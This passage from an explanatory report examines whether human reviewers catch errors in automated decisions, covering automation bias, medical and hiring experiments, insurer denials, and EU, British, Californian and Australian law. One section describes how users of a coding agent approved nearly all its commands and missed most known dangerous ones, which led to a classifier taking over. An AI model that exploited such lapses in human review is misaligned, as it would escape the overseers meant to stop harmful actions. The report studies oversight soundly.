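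In an earlier trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult a language model also left good advice unused. They scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those without access, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

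These results conflict less than they appear to. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where any forecaster is sometimes wrong. Checking whether a claimant meets the conditions for a payment is closer to diagnosis, while bail and lending decisions rely on forecasts. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues don't fit this division, however, so an agency would be unwise to assume it knows whether its own staff will trust a system too much or too little.

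### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why monitoring automated industrial plants and aircraft is a bad job to give to a person. She observed that designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to monitor whether the automatic system is working properly, although they installed it because it does the job better than the operator does.

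Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching a system run itself may have lost some of hers by the time she has to take over, which is likely to be when something unusual has gone wrong. Her successors may never have run the process by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

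The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) now similarly warns clinicians that if an AI model rarely errs, they may become less vigilant and miss the few mistakes it makes. When a model's error rate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the formula raises the ratio that reviewers must exceed from 19 to 99, while they are likely to catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence that skills fade at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after it arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the doctors'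 workload may explain part of the drop. Still, Bainbridge would have predicted such a drop, and it appeared within months rather than over a generation.

### Averages from hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in decision support. The paper reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one.

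People working with an AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (an effect size of -0.23). In the average experiment, letting the better performer make every decision would therefore have been more accurate.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (an effect size of 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (an effect size of -0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People judging the reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Help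 from the AI raised their accuracy at identifying birds from 81 to 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Public agencies usually buy a model because they expect it to be more accurate than their staff. In the experiments, human review did harm when the model was more accurate than the reviewers. However, the experiments mostly used short tasks with frequent errors, and a caseworker who has met the claimant may know things that no participant could have known.

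Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, with 420 mostly newer papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone. The data are also open to some doubt because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

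### Students, recruiters and bankers

Human review can make a system more popular without making it more accurate. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students saw a short profile of each person and could take advice from either a statistical model or other people, which were equally accurate. When they had to accept the advice unchanged, 66 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust it, the share rose by seven percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions.

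The students made the predictions less accurate by adjusting them. They were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to change the estimate by less. They had little information apart from the profile, so they had no good way to recognise an estimate that was far off. Someone with better information might have done better, but the experiment is a fair model of the position of a clerk who sees a score and a summary page.

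Reviewers may also disagree with the system's designers about what an error is. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one from each pair. Some worked alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

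The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI to the same extent. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. Neither removed the preference for German applicants. In its summary, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

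Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants as averse to algorithms, because even a strongly favoured applicant was chosen only about 55 per cent of the time. Participants followed the advice enough to spread the generic AI's bias but too little to gain from its accuracy. They also had a reason to take the biased advice, since they earned more if the people they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI completely than from their own choices. Real recruiters have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

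### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

Employers often don't give reviewers the time to think that experiments usually do. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, an American health insurer. A program called PxDx checked the procedure on each bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and sent the mismatches to company doctors to refuse. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting refusals in batches of 50.

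Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so *d* and *f* were both close to zero and the refusals were about as accurate as the list. Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that PxDx is simple sorting software that uses no AI, speeds up payment for routine procedures, and denies nobody care because it is used after treatment. These points have some merit, since a doctor adds little by rechecking whether two codes match. But a patient whose claim is refused may have to pay the bill, and the doctor's signature suggests that someone considered whether the patient needed the test.

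A second dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to estimate how long patients would need nursing care after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the tool predicted. Such a target would allow reviewers to disagree with the tool only rarely or by very little. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and that coverage decisions follow the criteria of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

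Families who sued UnitedHealth allege that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Even if the first figure is right, it covers only appealed denials and so is not an error rate for all denials, just as the aged-care reviews could not provide one for all assessments. The second figure is more troubling for oversight, because an insurer that hears from so few patients learns little about its mistakes. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims but allowed two, both based on the insurance contract, to proceed. In March a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit by patients against Cigna continue. Neither judge decided whether the denials were wrong or how carefully anyone had read the files.

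### Approving an AI agent's commands

Software developers now review machine decisions all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer, including ones that delete files. It originally asked for permission before each command or file change. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic's engineers, describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

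In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers so that a classifier (a second AI system) judges the commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users had been approving 97 per cent of requests. That doesn't prove they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 per cent of the commands were harmless.

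A test with commands already known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the classifier stopped 937. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more requests. Users rejected the agent's plans much more often, 39 per cent of the time. People probably read plans more carefully because they see them less often and can tell what they are for, though they may also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

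Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. A complete comparison would also count the safe commands that people and the classifier blocked. But *f* matters less here than it would in a benefits office, because a user who blocks a safe command loses only a few moments, while approving a dangerous one may destroy a database.

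### What reviewers need

Some reviewers catch most of a system's errors. In a laboratory experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined the same 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's suggestion and once without, two weeks apart. They were right 87.2 per cent of the time alone and 96.4 per cent with the AI, which was itself right about 91 per cent of the time. The published figures imply that the AI got 91 of every 1,000 diagnoses wrong, and that the clinicians corrected about 61 of these while overturning only about six correct ones. They were therefore about 100 times as likely to overturn a wrong suggestion as a right one. A ratio of about 10 would have been enough to match the AI's accuracy.

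Clinicians still showed automation bias. Of the 290 mistakes they made while using the AI, 132 were on scans they had diagnosed correctly without it. None of the 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed thought the AI had misled them, so an agency can't find out how much its staff defer to a model by asking them.

These clinicians had advantages that the Swiss students lacked. They knew how to read the scan itself and had the patient's history. Before the test, the researchers showed them examples of the AI's mistakes, and during it each suggestion came with a figure for how reliable the AI had been on similar outputs. The researchers also identified a range of less certain suggestions that were more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They calculated from the existing answers that hiding these suggestions would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 per cent, but they did not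 test this.

The best evidence from a working public agency comes from De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk families. The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's actual record. Researchers could not have set up such a trial on purpose, because it put children at risk.

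The staff disregarded many of the wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. When social workers visited the investigated families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores had been too low and 15 per cent of the others. So the staff had noticed real signs of danger that the displayed scores did not reflect.

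The reviewers were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the families the software flagged as highest-risk and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake, a modest difference. Some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed an investigation because of factors the software did not include, so 57 per cent is not an error rate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well partly because they had independent information. They had heard the call and could look up the correct records in the county's database. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also improved when they learned more about the patient. Without such information, a reviewer can only compare the score with her impression of what scores are usually like. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research that people defer to an AI more when its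 output is harder to verify, so independent information is especially important when nobody can inspect the model. The hardship clerk, for example, can telephone the claimant's landlord even though she cannot check how 400 trees produced minus 0.08.

The hotline staff also had time to look things up, unlike Cigna's doctors. The time a reviewer needs depends on the task. The knee clinicians took an average of 9.4 seconds per scan with the AI, which is long enough for a trained clinician to read one image but too short to review a file of bank statements. If the agency can't spend twenty minutes on each of its 3,000 daily claims, it could spend twenty minutes on each of 200, chosen partly at random and partly because they look unusual.

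Reviewers also need real authority to overrule the system. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's consent to overrule the highest scores, but they did so in a third of those cases. Reviewers who are judged by how closely they follow the software will learn not to disagree with it. Australia's aged-care assessors may not override the algorithm at all, so their *d* is zero however many errors they notice.

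Of these conditions, organisations seem to neglect feedback most. The recruiters and bankers told Gaudeul and colleagues that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Feedback is hard to arrange in benefits, where a wrongly refused family may disappear from the records. An agency can compensate by adding test files with known faults to the clerks' queue, as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If a clerk catches 20 of 50 such files, her *d* is about 40 per cent, give or take 14 points. The agency can estimate *f* by rechecking a sample of the results she overturned and of those she left alone.

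Few agencies publish figures on how many errors their reviewers catch. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the European Union's AI legislation, argued that human overseers should be used only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in that particular use. Ben Green, a critic of oversight policies, has asked governments for similar evidence. Even a good result would need to be tested again as staff change. The Allegheny staff had learned to assess calls before they had the model, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not say whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

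## What does the law require of the human in the decision?

The main laws on automated decisions deal mostly with whether a person took part in the decision and whether she had the skill and authority to disagree with the software. They do not require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

In a hypothetical case, a large retailer receives 5,000 job applications, and a software tool rates them and recommends rejecting 4,000. A recruiter has the final say on each application. She accepts 98 per cent of the recommended rejections and reverses the other 80. Whether the rejected applicants have any rights regarding the tool's use depends on where they live and on what the recruiter did before confirming each rejection.

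### Article 22 and the word "solely"

In 1978 France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). The idea spread to the rest of Europe through a 1995 directive and then the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them "similarly significantly". The Dutch authority applied this article when it fined Uber.

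A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, as when an agency refuses a benefit or a company cancels a contract. Other serious effects are harder to define, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. The retailer's rejections therefore count as serious.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, an employer cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone press a button, even though the article, read literally, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The guidelines call for meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as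 solely automated. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the authorities that investigate complaints use them.

Article 22 permits full automation when the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

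The contract exception may help the retailer. The 2017 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to remove the irrelevant ones before it can hire anybody. It is debatable whether 5,000 applications are enough.

Under Article 22, an applicant whom the software rejected on its own can demand that a person review her case, but an applicant whose file a recruiter has properly considered cannot demand a second review. A company can therefore reduce its duties by adding a reviewer, and a reviewer who agrees quickly costs the company least. The guidelines are supposed to prevent this, but somebody has to prove that the review was a token one.

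### A credit score that was itself a decision

In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 applied even though a bank made the final decision. The bank had refused a loan to a woman known only as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ took the commissioner to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

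The judges held that "decision" was broad enough to include the calculation of a score, which SCHUFA's software performed automatically. Because the lender had turned OQ down, they also had to establish whether the score itself affected her significantly. They concluded that it did, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not because it lacked the information. Similarly, the court in the Loomis case used a COMPAS score without knowing how the developer had calculated it.

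SCHUFA could therefore produce such scores only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether German law provided a valid one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which companies must obey even if nobody complains.

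The CJEU located the decision at a stage before the bank's employees were involved, and did not examine what they did or call their involvement meaningless. Some commentators still take the ruling to mean that a human who nearly always follows a score does not count. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* comes close to this reading when it stresses that bank staff followed the scores in almost all credit decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, notes that the result rested on a factual finding about how banks responded to the scores. The judges set no percentage, so a lender that follows a score in 80 per cent of cases cannot tell whether the ruling applies to it.

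The retailer rejects 98 per cent of the applicants its tool marks down, which is close to "almost all cases". If an outside company rates job seekers on its own account and sells the ratings to many employers, as SCHUFA does with borrowers, each rating is probably a decision in itself. The argument is weaker if the retailer runs the tool or a contractor runs it on the retailer's instructions. The retailer is then responsible for both the rating and the rejection, so there is less of a gap in legal protection, and the CJEU tied its reasoning about that gap to cases with three parties. An applicant would have to argue that the rating plays the same determining role, or that the recruiter's review was token.

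### What a company has to explain

When Article 22 applies, the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. But the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

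An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the city of Vienna refused, saying the agency had already met its duty, although it had told her nothing more. She sued again. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the data it used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. He also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

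The CJEU recognised a more modest right, to a concise and easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this duty, and a company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. If the profile it disclosed differs from the real one, as CK's case suggested, the company must explain that too.

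The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A company might therefore satisfy the ruling without giving her any reason she could dispute. A chart of approximate weights could be harder to defend, because it may not describe what the model did.

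The CJEU held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a business secret. In Loomis, by contrast, Northpointe kept its weights even from the sentencing court. The GDPR does not govern criminal sentencing, but a European lender or employer could no longer keep such weights from the judge in a dispute over an automated decision.

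These rights can take a long time to enforce. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. That was more than five and a half years after the first judgment in CK's favour. Few people would pursue a case over a ten-euro phone contract for that long, and a job applicant will usually have found other work by then.

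### The AI Act's duties before and after a decision

Much of the argument over "solely" does not arise under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, because the Act's duties depend on what a system is for. It classes as high-risk most systems that filter job applications, assess people's creditworthiness or help public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits. The Act still covers the retailer if it adds a recruiter to the process.

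Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, developers must enable these people to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system.

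Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the retailer. The retailer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works and tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. Australia's aged-care assessors would not meet the oversight requirement, however well trained, because they have no authority to replace a result.

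Under Article 86, someone who believes that a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for an explanation. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, so a rejected applicant can use it even if the recruiter reviewed her application thoroughly. The explanation may be less informative than the one CK obtained, because a system's role in a decision differs from the principles by which it scored her.

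Together these articles require an employer to give its reviewer a fair chance to disagree with the system, but none of them specifies how often she must be right. A developer might supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a large override button, and the recruiter might still approve nearly everything. A warning did not stop the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment from following a biased AI. A regulator could treat such results as evidence that a design does not permit effective oversight, but the wording is loose enough for a company to argue that it has met its obligations.

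None of this helps applicants yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to postpone them (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the change became law in the summer. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use until the classification takes effect. A private employer's tool already on the market by the starting date will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives the retailer some reason to buy early.

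### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 itself, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Its draft kept the three situations in which full automation is allowed, but presented them as permissions. Under the draft, a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this abandoned the existing prohibition with its limited exceptions.

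Most of the practical effect would have come from the change to "necessary". A strict authority can currently tell the retailer that it does not need software to reject 4,000 people because it could hire more recruiters. The Commission's draft would have ruled out that argument.

Member states resisted the new structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note explaining a compromise text, describes keeping Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions. But the compromise moved much of the Commission's point about contracts into the preamble, which would state that full automation need not be the only possible way to make the decision. Courts use the preamble to interpret the articles, so the retailer would probably still benefit from that point.

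The member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position and faced more than 1,000 amendments. Until the two sides agree on a text, Article 22 remains as it was in 2018.

### Britain makes automation the default

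Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed the default rule against automating significant decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22. An organisation may now automate these decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Much tighter limits still apply where it uses sensitive data.

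The safeguards apply if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling (the automated evaluation of a person). Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

A British retailer could therefore remove the recruiter and let the tool reject all 4,000 applicants, as long as it offered a human review to those who asked. If 2 per cent asked and each review took twenty minutes, a recruiter would need about 27 hours to review the 80 files, whereas spending even five minutes on every file would take 333 hours. Reviewing 80 files properly may correct more mistakes than glancing at all 4,000. But reviews on request help only applicants who know about them and are confident enough to ask. A good applicant who assumes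 she was not wanted will not get one.

### California's description of a reviewer

California's privacy regulator has come closer to saying what the reviewer has to do. Its rules, approved in September 2025, impose duties on businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, from 1 January 2027. The duties apply if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. To avoid them, a business needs a human reviewer who meets three requirements:

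- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of her analysis.

A recruiter who sees only the tool's rating fails the second requirement, whatever her job title. The rule is consistent with evidence from the Allegheny child-abuse hotline, where independent information seems to have helped staff correct wrong scores. But it does not set a minimum time for the review, and a business that meets all three requirements is exempt from the duties. California has therefore kept the incentive that weakens Article 22.

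A retailer covered by the rules must notify applicants before using the tool and, on request, give them information about its logic and the outcome. People can usually opt out of automated decisions, but an employer need not offer an opt-out in hiring if it uses the tool only to assess someone's ability to do the job, and the tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

In September 2026 California also banned employers from using AI alone to fire workers, much as the Platform Work Directive requires a human to close a courier's account. The ban does not protect people the retailer never hired. How much it protects employees will depend on how much a manager must do before a dismissal no longer counts as made by AI alone.

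### Australia and the automation of judgement

Australia has no general equivalent of Article 22. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make. A rejected applicant could learn from the policy that the retailer uses such a tool, but she would not gain a right to have a person reconsider her application.

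The government is still planning the general legal framework for automated decisions by federal agencies that the Robodebt commission recommended in 2023. Meanwhile, a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, would let computers make evaluative judgements. A program can check whether an applicant is under 65 by comparing two dates, but whether a particular support is "reasonable and necessary", a phrase from the scheme's existing law, depends on the applicant's circumstances and on what people think the state should provide. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, which then advised the government on such matters, recommended that computers should generally make decisions by themselves only where no discretion was involved.

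Australian statutes need to authorise computer decisions explicitly because courts have doubted whether a computer can decide anything. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case, the tax office sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to release him from interest on his debt. Two of three federal judges held that this was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A law that treats the computer's output as a decision removes this uncertainty and gives people something to appeal against, but it does not ensure that a person has exercised judgement. If Parliament passes the disability bill before the general framework, agencies will have the power to automate such judgements before they have common duties governing its use.

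### Proving that a review was a rubber stamp

The retailer's position under each set of rules looks like this.

| Rules | When they reach the retailer | What a rejected applicant gains |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | If the review was a token one, or the rating itself counts as a decision | An explanation and, in most cases, human intervention and a chance to contest the result |
| AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | If the tool filters or evaluates applicants, whatever the recruiter does | Notice, an explanation of the tool's role, and a reviewer with training and authority |
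| British law | If there was no meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest the result |
| California's privacy rules, from 1 January 2027 | If the recruiter fails any of the three requirements | Notice and information, but often no opt-out |
| Australia's Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | If the tool makes or substantially helps to make the decision | A description in the privacy policy |

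Laws against discrimination also apply in all these places, whether a person or a program rejected the applicant. But most of her other rights, except those under the AI Act and the Australian rule, depend on showing what the recruiter did.

The 98 per cent figure is a reason to investigate but proves little by itself. If the job requires a driving licence and the tool mostly rejects people who have none, a careful recruiter would agree with it nearly every time. A lower figure would not prove much either, since a careless one could reverse every tenth rejection without reading any of them.

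The timing of decisions is better evidence. If the retailer's records show that she dealt with all 4,000 files in one eight-hour day, she spent an average of 7.2 seconds on each. That may be long enough to confirm that a licence is missing, but not to assess ten years of work experience. It can also help to know when rejections went out. Derek Mobley, a job applicant who sued the software company Workday in California, said he received one rejection at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

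An investigator can use access logs to check whether the recruiter opened the applications or only the page of ratings. The investigator should also examine the 80 reversals. If 75 of them were for applicants a store manager had asked about, the other applicants had almost no chance of a reversal. The investigator should also ask whether the recruiter's appraisal depends on her speed, and whether anyone has ever criticised her for disagreeing with the tool.

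The most direct test is to change the recommendation and leave the application unchanged. Suppose the retailer takes 100 applicants whom the tool rated highly, marks them as recommended rejections and mixes them with the rest. If the recruiter rejects 95 of them, she is following the label. If she shortlists 80, she is reading the files, and she may usually agree with the tool 98 per cent of the time just because the tool is good. The retailer would have to restore all 100 to the shortlist afterwards. The test measures her general practice, so it could not prove that she ignored any particular applicant's file.

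An applicant cannot run this test or see the logs. She has only her rejection letter and does not know that the recruiter agreed with the tool 3,920 times. The GDPR partly makes up for this by requiring companies to be able to show that they comply, and by letting data protection authorities demand the information they need to investigate. The AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and California's employment discrimination rules already require employers to keep data from such tools for four years. But logs of the tool's output are of limited use unless the employer also records what its reviewer did.

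The European Data Protection Board plans a coordinated enforcement action on recruitment in 2027. National authorities that choose to take part would examine the subject that year and compare their findings. They could ask employers for acceptance rates, review times and access logs, which no single applicant can obtain. Written policies alone would be much less useful, since the retailer can truthfully write that a recruiter makes every final decision.

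## Which remedies do not depend on a single reviewer?

In institutional oversight, a body such as a regulator, legislature or audit office checks whether and how others use a system. For example, a data protection authority that examines a retailer's access logs and review times may find a fault that no recruiter could see from the files she reviews. This approach relies less on the individual reviewer, but somebody still has to do the checking, and the organisation under examination can usually make that difficult.

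### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee software in government. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes on its own, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none define it precisely.

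Green argues that most people cannot do what these policies require of them. Much of his evidence comes from experiments on automation bias and explanations, but some concerns police work. Officers in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were.

Green also argues that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe enough to buy and then takes the blame when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bear more of the responsibility, because they introduced a tool known for its low accuracy on Black faces in the American city with the largest share of Black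 residents.

His claim about reviewers' abilities is a little too strong. He acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny child-abuse hotline overrode many wrong scores, and the clinicians who read knee scans with an AI's help did even better. But his objection to relying on reviewers would hold even if they were good at the job. If a government uses facial recognition to track protesters, careful reviewers who remove every false match make the tracking more effective.

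### Evidence first, then a vote

Green would require agencies to publish a report justifying their plan and then get approval before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. He would ban some uses outright, such as predictive policing. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision calls for judgement about an individual, and how far the algorithm can be trusted given the harm a mistake would do.

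If a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, software can do most of the deciding. If it needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them decide better.

An elected body or the public then approves or rejects the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before a city department can use surveillance technology, it must publish a report, and the city council must discuss the report at an open meeting and vote. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend "notice and comment", the procedure in which an agency publishes a draft regulation, collects comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

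This would take time and money, and delay can hurt the people Green wants to protect. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right that a model could greatly reduce jailing in New York without increasing crime, every month of hearings keeps people in jail who could have gone home. Green's rule for the mixed cases also favours existing officials, who do not have to prove how often they are right. A fairer rule would make the agency measure its current decisions in the same way and publish both figures.

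Legislators also lack technical expertise and depend on what an agency tells them. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that did not mention the income averaging. Councillors cannot check 25,000 thresholds in a learned model, but they can judge whether catching 40 more frauds is worth holding up 392 more honest claims, if the report presents that choice. Publishing the report also lets outsiders with the right skills notice what the agency left out, which they could not do with a confidential Cabinet paper.

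A council may still approve a system that mistreats a minority if most voters like it. Bans would prevent some of these cases, and courts would have to deal with the rest. Green gives reasons for his process but no results from places that have tried it. In 2022 he found no policy that required agencies to test people and software together before use. The EDPS has since recommended public evaluation and approval before deployment, in addition to human oversight.

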